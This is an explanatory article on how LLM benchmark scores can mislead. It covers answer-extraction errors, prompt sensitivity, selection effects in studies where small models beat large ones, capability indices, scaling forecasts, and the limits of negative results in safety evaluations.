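Suppose a test asks how many sheets of paper are left from 12 packs of 250 after someone uses 1,750. The answer key lists 1250. The grader is a short program that finds the last "=" or "answer is" in the text and reads the digits that follow, stopping at anything that isn't a digit.

| What the model writes | What the grader reads | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| 12 × 250 = 3000, and 3000 − 1750 = 1250 | 1250 | right |
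| 12 × 250 = 3000, and 3000 − 1750 = 1,250 | 1 | wrong |
| the correct calculation, then 2% off for damaged sheets, "= 1225" | 1225 | wrong |
| a long introduction and "12 × 250 = 3000", where the length limit ends the answer | 3000 | wrong |
| "The answer is 2250", after a prompt that allowed only the final number | 2250 | wrong |

The second answer is correct, but the grader marks it wrong because of the comma. In the third and fourth, the model takes the right approach but loses the point by writing too much. The fifth model had no room to write out the two steps and made a mistake it might have avoided by doing so.

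Any of these can reverse a ranking if it affects one model more than another. Suppose that a model answers a share a of the items correctly, and that the grader misses a share m of those correct answers but never accepts a wrong one. The score is then

a × (1 − m)

If a larger model answers 90% of questions correctly but the grader misses 20% of those correct answers, it scores 72%. A smaller model that answers 80% correctly scores 76% if the grader misses 5% of its correct answers.

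### How many correct answers graders miss

Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026), in *BERT-as-a-Judge*, measured these losses for 36 models on 15 tasks. They told each model to end its response with "Final answer:" followed by its answer, then graded the responses with a pattern-matching program. For comparison, they had another language model judge whether each answer meant the same as the correct answer. This judge agreed with human graders on 97.5% of 3,212 answers. The table shows how many points two model families lost when the program graded them.

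| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 1B | 0.9 | 11.9 |
| Llama-3 3B | 13.1 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 23.3 | 5.4 |
| Llama-3 70B | 1.1 | 30.4 |
| Qwen-3 0.6B | 20.8 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-3 4B | 3.2 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-3 8B | 7.0 | 15.2 |
| Qwen-3 14B | 19.3 | 15.0 |
| Qwen-3 32B | 23.8 | 10.3 |

In mathematics, Llama-3 70B would have to be 25 points better than the 8B model to get the same score from the scoring program. Nearly all of its loss came from responses in which the program couldn't find a final answer. On multiple choice, the program usually found Qwen-3 32B's answer but failed to match it to the key.

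Rigid grading sometimes hurts the smaller model more, though. On multiple choice, the 8B Llama lost 22 points more than the 70B one, and larger models tended to make fewer formatting errors across the study.

In the same study, when the prompt allowed only the final answer, without any working, the average GSM8K score fell from 73.6 to 43.1. The average MMLU score fell only from 62.0 to 59.4, presumably because most MMLU questions need less working.

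Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, used two methods to grade the same answers from twelve models to 406 questions about Indian financial regulation, so neither the prompt nor the models' behaviour could affect the comparison. A 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model came last under strict text matching, behind the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but Gemma 3 came last when a judge model graded the answers. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which with only twelve models is indistinguishable from zero. Some of the difference between the rankings must be chance, since the judge's scores all lay between 87 and 95.

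Pall found that answer length did not predict which of the strict grader's misses the judge would overturn, once he controlled for question type and model. So even when grading clearly distorts a ranking, long answers may not be the reason.

Unreliable grading can also make models look more sensitive to the prompt than they are. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, tested seven models with 12 prompts that posed the same questions in different words. On ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they first scored four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters by the option to which each model assigned the highest probability. Gemma-2 scored from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt, and the correlation between model rankings from different prompts averaged only 0.30. When a judge model graded the models' written answers instead, the correlation rose to 0.92.

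On MATH, rankings were about as stable with the usual grading program, which checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, as with a judge model. Changing the prompt can also change whether a model answers correctly. When people graded the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark, only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, got the same verdict with all 12 prompts.

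### Shorter answers on 115 selected items

The strongest claim that prompts hide the ability of larger models comes from *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, by Hakim (2026). Hakim gave 1,485 items from five benchmarks to 31 models of 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 items (7.7%), the small models' average accuracy was more than 5 points higher than the large models'. "Small" meant up to 10 billion parameters and "large" meant at least 70 billion. The average gap on these items was 28.4 points. (The paper also gives 24.6 and 39.9 points for what seems to be the same gap.)

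Hakim's explanation is that large models write too much, which leads to errors. On the 115 items, their answers averaged 202 tokens, compared with 127 for small models. To test this explanation, Hakim ran three small and four large models on the same items with three prompts. The ordinary prompt set no length limit for most tasks. The brief prompt asked for under 50 words in mathematics, 10 words on yes/no questions, and a letter with one sentence of explanation on multiple choice. The third prompt asked for only the answer.

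| Prompt | Small models | Large models | Gap | Median length, large models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.4 | 40.2 | 44.2 | 197 tokens |
| Brief | 81.3 | 66.5 | 14.8 | 78 tokens |
| Answer only | 69.5 | 61.7 | 7.8 | 57 tokens |

The brief prompt raised the large models' scores by 26.3 points and lowered the small models' scores by 3.1. The answer-only prompt narrowed the gap further, but partly because it lowered the small models' scores by almost 15 points.

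The results differed a lot by benchmark. In this table, a positive gap means that the small models were ahead.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, ordinary prompt | Gap, brief prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy | 28 | 71.4 | 18.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 29 | 56.0 | 21.6 |
| BoolQ | 34 | 23.5 | 24.3 |
| MMLU-STEM | 11 | 27.3 | −15.9 |
| GSM8K | 13 | 13.1 | −7.7 |

The large models overtook the small ones on GSM8K and on MMLU-STEM, the science and mathematics part of MMLU. Hakim takes these reversals as proof that ordinary prompts hide large models' superior ability. But the reversals rest on 24 items, and the 7.7-point lead on GSM8K is a difference of one item out of 13.

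### What selection alone would produce

Hakim chose the 115 items because the larger model had lost on them, so every gap was positive before the experiment began. As with other items chosen this way, some of the gap should disappear on any new test. The brief prompt produced new answers, but the ordinary prompt hardly counts as a new test, since the models always chose the most probable word and would mostly have repeated the answers that got the items selected.

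A simple example shows how large the effect could be. Hakim's list has 19 small models and 4 large ones. Suppose each has a 70% chance of getting any item right with any prompt, so size and brevity make no difference. About 38% of the items would still meet the selection rule by luck alone. On those items, the small models would average about 74% and the large ones about 48%. With a new prompt, both groups would return to 70%, so the large models would gain 22 points and the small ones would lose 4.

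That is close to what Hakim found. The brief prompt helped large models and barely affected small ones, so Hakim argues that brevity must be the cause. But the example produces the same lopsided change without any effect of brevity. The average over the four large models depends more on luck than the average over the 19 small ones, so the rule mostly picks items on which the large models were unlucky.

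The example probably exaggerates the effect, since a model that fails an item with one prompt is more likely than usual to fail it with another. The effect also depends on the number of models in each group. Hakim's text gives 10 small and 11 large models, which doesn't match the list. With the text's numbers, luck would produce a gap of about 18 points, and a new test would change both groups by similar amounts.

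Hakim also chose the four large models partly because they did especially badly on these items, so their gap started at 44.2 points instead of 28.4. The paper therefore describes the two-thirds reduction in the gap as an upper bound.

The other 1,370 items were never tested with the brief or answer-only prompts, since the experiment's 2,415 answers equal 7 models × 115 items × 3 prompts. So we don't know whether brief answers raise the large models' overall scores. If brief answers lowered accuracy by 2.2 points on the other items, that would cancel the gain on the 115.

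The paper also reports a "best" model size for each benchmark, from 0.5 billion parameters on BoolQ and MMLU-STEM to 3 billion on GSM8K. These figures almost certainly describe only the 115 items that small models won, where the best size will naturally be small. They appear in the analysis of those items, along with negative correlations between size and accuracy on four of the five benchmarks. It is hard to see how such correlations could hold for whole benchmarks, since the large models led by 10.5 points on what the paper calls normal items.

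### A change in the form of the answer

On the three multiple-choice benchmarks, the brief and answer-only prompts also asked for a letter, while the ordinary prompt gave only the question followed by "Answer:". Hakim's grader marked an answer wrong if it couldn't find a letter, so a model that explained the right option in words could have gained a point just by naming its letter.

Those three benchmarks account for about nine-tenths of the fall in the gap, if we weight each benchmark by its number of items. The starting gap of 71.4 points on ARC-Easy is also suspicious, because these are easy school science questions. Hakim checked 200 randomly chosen answers and found that the grader had read 98.5% of them correctly. But only about 15 of the 200 would have come from the 115 items, where any large-model answers that the grader missed would be concentrated.

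BoolQ's ordinary prompt already asked for only "Yes" or "No", while the brief prompt asked for a reason as well. The gap hardly changed between these two prompts, which required similar forms of answer. Hakim suggests that the large models needed room to connect sentences in the passage, but the brief prompt nominally allowed a longer answer than the ordinary one. The BoolQ result fits the grading explanation better. It is also some evidence that selection is not the full explanation, unless the two prompts were too similar to change many answers.

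To separate the effect of brevity from the effect of item selection, a researcher could write two ordinary prompts that differ only in wording, plus a brief one. All three would ask for the answer in the same form, and people or a judge model would grade the answers by meaning. The researcher would select items using the first ordinary prompt, then measure the gap on those items with the other two. If the gap fell from 44 points to 20 with the second ordinary prompt and to 15 with the brief one, brevity would explain only about 5 points of the fall. Running all three prompts on every item would also show the effect on overall scores.

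### Step-by-step answers about images

Saxena and colleagues instead made answers longer. Their original prompts for multiple-choice questions asked for only the letter of an option. They then re-tested the 375 cases described earlier, in which a smaller model had led a larger one by at least five questions, and asked both models to think step by step.

The smaller model's median lead fell from eight questions to zero. It still led by at least five questions in 96 of the 375 cases, while the larger model led by at least five in 101, and the gap was under five in the other 178. Some of this change came from the smaller models getting worse. Their accuracy fell in 251 cases, and the average change across all 375 was a loss of 3.9 points for the smaller models and a gain of 5.2 for the larger ones.

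The smaller models' lead shrank both when Hakim asked for less writing and when Saxena and colleagues asked for more. Text questions may call for brevity and image questions for reasoning, but selection alone could also have shrunk the lead in both studies.

The larger model led by at least five questions in 48% of the 10,434 comparisons, and the smaller model did so in 3.6%. After a correction for the number of comparisons, 2,478 of the larger models' leads were statistically significant, compared with 16 of the smaller models'.

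Even so, luck can't explain all 375 cases. If they had been ordinary comparisons that happened to favor the smaller model, we would expect it to be clearly ahead in about 4% of them on a new test, as in the full set. It was clearly ahead in 26%. The comparison is rough because the other 10,059 comparisons were never run with the step-by-step prompt, and the usual rate with that prompt may be different.

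Saxena and colleagues ran something close to the control that Hakim's experiment lacks. They retested six of the strongest cases, all from BLINK, with the answer options in a different order and without asking for longer answers. The smaller model stayed ahead in all 11 retests, although one lead fell from 30 questions to 9. Here too, the smaller model's lead is unlikely to come from correct answers that the scoring missed. GPT-5.4 examined 1,300 questions that only the smaller model had got right and found none where the larger model had given the correct answer in the wrong form.

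How often the lead survived step-by-step reasoning also depended on the kind of question. It survived in 49% of cases on MME, which asks yes/no questions mostly about what an image shows, and in 42% on BLINK, but in 8% on the test set of MMMU, which has university-level questions. The median lead had started at 7 questions on both MME and MMMU. The researchers suggest that writing out the steps may help when a question is hard to reason about and do little when the model has misread the image, but they haven't tested this.

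### What one prompt shows about ability

A correct answer is good evidence that a model can do an item, unless it was a lucky guess. A wrong grade is weaker evidence that it can't, because the model may have lacked room to work, added a mistaken step or written its answer in a form the grader missed. Llama 3.1 405B scored 41.5% on Hakim's 115 items with the ordinary prompt and 67.2% with the brief one. The first score understated what the model could do on those items, whether brevity, answer form or chance caused the rise.

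Giving a model credit for every item it gets right with at least one prompt would reward guessing. On a question with four options, a model that guesses independently with each of 12 prompts has a 97% chance of being right at least once. It is fairer to try the same number of prompts with each model on one set of items, then test the model with its best prompt on a different set.

The score under one fixed prompt still matters to someone who plans to use the model with that prompt. If a company's software can read answers in only one format, the company can't use a correct answer in another format, and Pall considers strict grading the right measure in that case. But it is a mistake to treat such a score as a measure of reasoning or knowledge.

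If a larger model still fails when the prompt gives it room to reason and the grader reads its answer correctly, the failure is more likely to reflect a real weakness. One BLINK question marks one point on a pale wall and another on a dark sofa, and asks which point lies on the darker surface. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL answered correctly with both the short and the step-by-step prompt, while the 235-billion-parameter version answered both times that the colours were about the same. In its written reasoning, the larger model placed both points on the sofa.

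## What benchmark scores can show about capability and progress

The larger Qwen3-VL model's mistake about the sofa shows only that it got one question wrong. Readers of benchmark results usually want to know something broader, such as whether the model is worse at judging brightness or whether adding parameters has stopped helping. Answering those questions requires assumptions that readers can't check from the score alone.

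Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, borrows the term "construct validity" from psychology to discuss this problem. A measurement has construct validity if it reflects what researchers want to measure. For example, users care more about whether a model can do mathematics than about whether it does well on one particular set of mathematics problems.

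### Four claims based on a score

| Claim about a model | What it assumes | What can break it |
|---|---|---|
| It gets more of these items right | The answer keys are correct and the grader reads the answers properly | Wrong labels, correct answers that the grader misses |
| It is better at the task | Other seeds, items and prompts would give the same result, and the items really require the ability | Fine-tuning noise, small test sets, unsuitable prompts, misleading items |
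| It is more capable in general | The tasks represent the abilities we care about, in sensible proportions | A gain or loss on only a few tasks |
| It shows progress in the field | The gain comes from its size or design, and not from luck, tuning or leaked test questions | Failed training, differences in data or compute |

A reversal can disprove one of these claims and leave the others intact. BERT-xlarge was worse than BERT-large at RACE, at four other tasks and at predicting text, so its low scores were a fair measure of that model, but they didn't show that any BERT of that size had to be worse. The smallest PaLM model's 100% on Modus Tollens was also a correct score, but it wasn't evidence of logical ability, because the right answer was always "Yes". When Gromov and colleagues removed layers from Llama-2-70B, its MMLU score held up while its GSM8K score fell, so the steady MMLU score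 didn't mean that the model's general capability was unchanged.

These problems also need different remedies. Running more seeds won't correct a wrong answer key. Even with a perfect key, researchers would still have to check whether two models were trained equally well.

### An average that changes with one task

The ALBERT depth experiment by Lan and colleagues shows how much an average can depend on what goes into it. Each SQuAD score below is the mean of F1 and the share of exactly correct answers, which is how they computed their averages.

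| Layers | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE | All five tasks | Without RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 86.80 | 80.40 | 83.3 | 91.5 | 68.7 | 82.14 | 85.50 |
| 48 | 86.55 | 80.35 | 83.4 | 91.9 | 66.9 | 81.82 | 85.55 |

The 24-layer model has the higher average over all five tasks, but the 48-layer model has the higher average if we leave out RACE. RACE makes up 20% of the average when all five tasks are weighted equally. The two models would tie if RACE made up about 2.7% and the other four tasks shared the rest equally.

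Neither gap is a good reason to rank the models. The 0.05-point lead without RACE could come from rounding, since the scores are published to one decimal place and rounding could shift the difference between the averages by up to 0.1. The 0.32-point lead with RACE is no larger than the difference a change in training made to the 24-layer model. The drop on RACE may be real, but if so, it is a finding about RACE that the average obscures.

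### Combining many benchmarks

A more ambitious approach is to combine dozens of benchmarks and estimate how hard each one is. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They fitted the formula

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α sets how steeply the score rises. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, so a model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Two models don't need to have taken the same tests, as long as other models link those tests together.

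The research organisation Epoch AI uses this method for its Epoch Capabilities Index, which it keeps up to date. The index's zero point and units are arbitrary, so Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

The index can compare models released years apart, which a single benchmark usually can't do. The slope of the S-curve is proportional to score × (1 − score), which is 0.25 at a score of 50% and 0.0475 at 95%. A one-point error in the score therefore shifts the capability estimate about five times as much at 95% as at 50%. A benchmark can hardly distinguish between models that score close to 0% or 100%.

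The index still depends on which benchmarks it includes and how they are divided. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without changing any model's answers. They also think their collection leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, which is some evidence that a single number can describe a model's capability. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and it was nearly as high for benchmarks from different categories (0.68) as for those from the same category (0.79). But the correlation is high partly because the models range so widely in capability. A model from 2019 will rank below one from 2025 on almost any test, which raises the correlation without showing that two similar models would rank in the same order on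 every benchmark.

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* looked for the combinations of benchmarks that best explain the differences between models. The first combination, which had positive weights on every benchmark listed for it, explained about half the variance. The second, which was only borderline significant, distinguished models that are good at carrying out tasks on a computer but weaker at vision and mathematics. The five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Claude.

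The post offers two explanations for the dominant first combination. There may be one underlying ability, so that improving it improves everything, or many separate abilities that developers work on at the same time because customers want all of them. Benchmark scores would look much the same either way, but the second explanation gives less reason to expect gains on tested tasks to carry over to untested ones. The post treats the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the second explanation.

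Kearns found something similar in scores on 19 subtasks of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. A standard analysis produced one dominant factor, which partly tracked model size and accounted for 72% of the variance that the factors explained. When Kearns put the scores on a different scale and included model size in the analysis, two factors of similar importance (41% and 36%) replaced it. Kearns sees this as a benefit of separating size from capability. But using the new scale without including model size produced almost the same two factors, so the change of scale probably accounts for most of the difference. A single capability number is a useful summary, but how dominant it looks depends partly on statistical choices.

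### How well size predicts a score

Kearns also tested how well parameter count predicts scores on the same subtasks. Parameter count explained 52% of the variance in scores on Ruin Names, where a model picks a funny one-letter change to a name, but only 12% on Web of Lies, where it works out whether someone is telling the truth. The models came from many developers, so differences in data, training length and fine-tuning probably account for much of the rest.

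Size predicts scores better when those other things stay the same. *RM-R1* (2025) gives an example with reward models, which judge the answers of other models. In two existing series, versions with 7 or 8 billion parameters outperformed versions with 20 or 27 billion. But when the researchers trained Qwen2.5 models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with the same recipe, the larger models had higher average scores across three benchmarks.

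Even within a model family, a larger model can score lower than a smaller one. *SRRM* (2026) tested three Qwen2.5 models on remembering information from long texts, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model beat both the 0.5-billion and 3-billion versions on all three measures. *SRRM* argues that this consistency rules out a quirk of one measure. That's reasonable, but the same trained models were used for all three measures, so a weakness in how the largest model was trained, or in how it responded to the prompts, could have affected all its scores.

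Tay and colleagues accept that a tiny model is unlikely to beat a very large one, however well designers configure it. But designers usually choose between models of similar size, and in those cases a model's shape can matter more than its parameter count.

Training compute may be a better guide than model size, since it also reflects how much text a model was trained on. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) relates compute to the scores of about 7,000 models on six benchmarks. It distinguishes base models, which have only been pre-trained, from post-trained models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions or reason. Base models trained with more compute often scored below those trained with less.

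For post-trained models, Zhang and colleagues estimated a boundary, the score that only 2% of models exceed at a given level of compute. This boundary rose with compute much more consistently than individual models' scores did. Some of that consistency comes from looking only at the top scores, which leaves out larger models that did badly. The formula for the boundary also doesn't allow it to fall as compute increases.

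They then tested the boundary on models released in the following months. The share of models below it differed from the intended 98% by 2.2 percentage points on average, compared with 3.6 points for a boundary that ignored compute. Accounting for compute therefore improved predictions of the best attainable scores, but only modestly by this measure.

### Smaller models that outscore older, larger ones

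Zhang and colleagues also estimated how the boundary moved over time for models with 13 billion parameters. On the hardest problems in MATH, it rose from 3% for the earliest models in their data to 94% for the latest, from early 2026. By the same fit, even a 400-billion-parameter model would have reached less than 10% at the start of the period. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that relies more on knowledge, the boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose only from 15% to 52%, and larger models kept a clear advantage.

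Training a model with few parameters can still take a lot of compute. At six operations per parameter per token, training 13 billion parameters on 13 trillion tokens takes about 10²⁴ operations, as many as training 130 billion parameters on 1.3 trillion tokens. Zhang and colleagues found that the MATH boundary advanced mainly at high levels of compute, so longer training may explain part of the small models' gains.

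Better methods also contribute to progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, based on the relation between capability and compute in three Llama families. This is very uncertain, and their estimates range from no reduction to a fiftyfold one.

Test questions that leak into training text can raise scores without any progress in capability. Zhang and colleagues looked for this in AIME 2025 by checking whether models released after the test appeared did better on it than their scores on another mathematics test would predict. Among 90 results, these models did slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.15). A modest effect is still possible, and the check covered only this test.

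Among leading commercial models, those sold as small versions now often beat older flagship models. Ho and colleagues estimate the capability of OpenAI's o4-mini, at its high reasoning setting, at 2.47, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5, released about two months earlier. On the rescaled index, Epoch AI lists GPT-5 nano at 138.8 and GPT-5 mini at 142.0, both well above the 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released the year before.

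These examples provide little evidence about the effect of parameter count, because leading developers rarely disclose that number. Data on training compute are scarce too, as Epoch AI has noted for closed models. The small versions in these examples also reason at length before they answer, so they may use more compute per question than the older models did.

### Forecasting a larger model's score

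If scores rise predictably with size or compute, researchers can train a few small models and forecast how a much larger one will do. One common method works through the pre-training loss. It assumes that

score ≈ a × exp(c × loss) + b

and estimates a, b and c from small models. This is the kind of relation that fitted well on only 18 of the 46 tasks (39%) in the 2025 study by Lourie and colleagues. They sorted the other tasks into five groups: scores that fell, that went up and down, that were very noisy, that showed no trend, or that rose in a sudden jump.

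The forecast can also depend on which text researchers use to measure the loss. One comparison used CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, and models pre-trained on one of two text collections, RedPajama or C4. The RedPajama models seemed to improve sooner when the loss was measured on C4 text. The order reversed when it was measured on computer code in 100 programming languages, although the models and their CoQA scores were the same.

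Some irregular results may come from the experiments rather than the tasks. In one study, BoolQ scores showed no trend because the models' losses were too similar, but a second study with a wider range of losses found a trend. Lourie and colleagues excluded the SIQA task because a version of the testing software contained wrong answers. This kind of forecast worked 39% of the time in one large set of experiments, but better measurement could probably raise that rate.

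Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, present the strongest opposing evidence. They trained models of up to 17 billion parameters in 130 experiments and predicted scores directly from training compute, without using the loss. Their formula is

−log Q = A / K^α

where Q is the accuracy, rescaled so that guessing scores zero, K is the training compute, and A and α are constants for each benchmark. Suppose that a tenfold increase in compute halves −log Q. Each tenfold increase then replaces the score with its square root, so a score of 0.4% would rise to 6%, 25%, 50%, 71% and 84%.

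When fitted to smaller training runs, the formula predicted scores for runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute, with a mean error of 2.0 points across 12 benchmarks. The error ranged from 0.5 points on SciQ, a set of science questions, to 5.6 points on GSM8K.

The two studies contradict each other less than they seem to. Krajewski and colleagues used one training recipe, chose the learning rate with a method meant to transfer between model sizes, and kept the number of tokens per parameter fixed for these forecasts. They also left out runs that scored less than 5 points above guessing, because their results were noisier. Under these conditions, task scores can be quite predictable. An error of 2 points is still larger than many gaps between models of similar size, so the method is more useful for forecasting large gains than for choosing between closely matched designs.

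Forecasts can come from a neural network instead of a formula. The network that Hu and colleagues trained to predict task accuracy also worked on model families and tasks it had not seen in training.

Aggregate scores should be easier to forecast than scores on single tasks, since some of the errors cancel. If 40 benchmarks each strayed from their trends by 5 points, independently of one another, their average would stray by 5 / √40, or about 0.8 points. But averaging doesn't remove errors that tasks share, such as those caused by a new training method that improves many tasks at once.

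Ho and colleagues found that the capability of the best models, as measured by the index, grew by about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A straight line fitted to the data up to September 2024 would have slightly underestimated capability over the following year, which they attribute to the arrival of reasoning models.

They also estimated that the growth rate nearly doubled in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. This is weak evidence on its own, because the same method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Epoch AI later found a clear acceleration in several other measures, but warned that it might not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check.

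These trends describe the best models over time, so they reflect better data and methods as well as more compute. We can't use them to determine how much a larger model would gain from its size alone.

### How the choice of metric creates or hides jumps

A steady improvement in accuracy can look like a sudden jump in benchmark scores. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model earns credit only if every step is correct. If three models have per-step accuracies of 50%, 80% and 95%, and errors are independent, they will score about 0.1%, 11% and 60%. Someone who saw only the scores might think that a new ability had appeared between the second model and the third.

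Metrics can also hide progress. If a smaller model gives the right option a 5% probability and a larger model gives it 24%, the larger model's multiple-choice answer is still wrong if it gives another option 30%. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that scores flatten as they approach 100%, or sooner if some labels are wrong, which can hide gains in the strongest models.

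Researchers disagree about how many jumps in benchmark scores the choice of metric explains. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes early studies that found that large models' abilities could not be predicted from small models, and later studies that attributed this to the choice of metric. Lourie and colleagues argue that a different metric can smooth out some jumps but not others.

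The choice of metric can even change which task model size affects more. In Zhang and colleagues' late-period results, size has a larger effect on MATH than on MMLU-Pro if we measure it in log-odds, the logarithm of score / (1 − score), but a smaller effect if we measure it in percentage points. Going from 13 to 70 billion parameters would raise the boundary by about 4 points on MATH, where it is already at 94%, and by about 18 points on MMLU-Pro.

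### Consequences for safety evaluation

Safety evaluators test whether a model can do something dangerous, such as carry out a cyberattack. Failing such a test, like failing an ordinary benchmark, is only weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, even when a larger model scores below a smaller one.

A model that fails 100 independent attempts could still have a true success rate as high as about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, another 100 attempts would have a 95% chance of producing at least one success. In Krajewski and colleagues' programming tests, allowing more attempts raised the success rate predictably, and the effect was stronger for models with more training compute. A test with one attempt per problem can therefore miss part of a larger model's advantage.

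Post-training can also bring out abilities that a base model barely shows. Zhang and colleagues found that on MATH and IFEval, a test of following instructions, base models scored far below the best post-trained models with similar compute. If other people will be able to fine-tune a model, evaluators should do so too before they conclude that it lacks an ability.

A smaller model's failure on a task doesn't show that a larger one will fail. PaLM scored 20% on Hindsight Neglect at 8 billion parameters and 88% at 540 billion. Forecasting may not give enough warning of a dangerous ability either, because Krajewski and colleagues left out low scores, and an evaluator would have to work with such scores if the ability were only starting to appear.

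Small models need testing too. A rule that exempted all models below 13 billion parameters might have seemed safe when the best of them solved 3% of hard mathematics problems, but it would seem much less safe once the best solved 94%. Mathematical ability isn't dangerous, but small models could gain dangerous abilities in the same way.

### What a sound size comparison reports

How much evidence a comparison needs depends on the claim. Someone choosing between two released models can treat each as a finished product, and doesn't need to know what a second pre-training run would have produced. A researcher who claims that extra parameters or layers caused a difference does need to know, and should report:

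- Several seeds for each size, with the spread of scores and the number of failed runs. If repeating the pre-training costs too much, the conclusion should cover only the models tested.
- The training settings for each size, and how thoroughly the researchers searched for them.
- The score on every task next to the average, and each model's answer to every item. Other researchers can then change the weights, run paired tests and find out where the larger model lost.
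- Results from several prompts on the whole benchmark, along with the grading method.
- The share of answer keys that experts have checked and found wrong. This share can be large even in a prominent benchmark. Epoch AI gives an error rate of 40 to 43% for the first version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and rescales the scores to allow for it. If 43% of the items are faulty and no model gets credit for them, a score of 40% becomes 70%. Rescaling doesn't change which model is ahead, though, so a ranking that depends on faulty items needs corrected keys.
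- The training compute, with the number of parameters, the number of tokens and any post-training.
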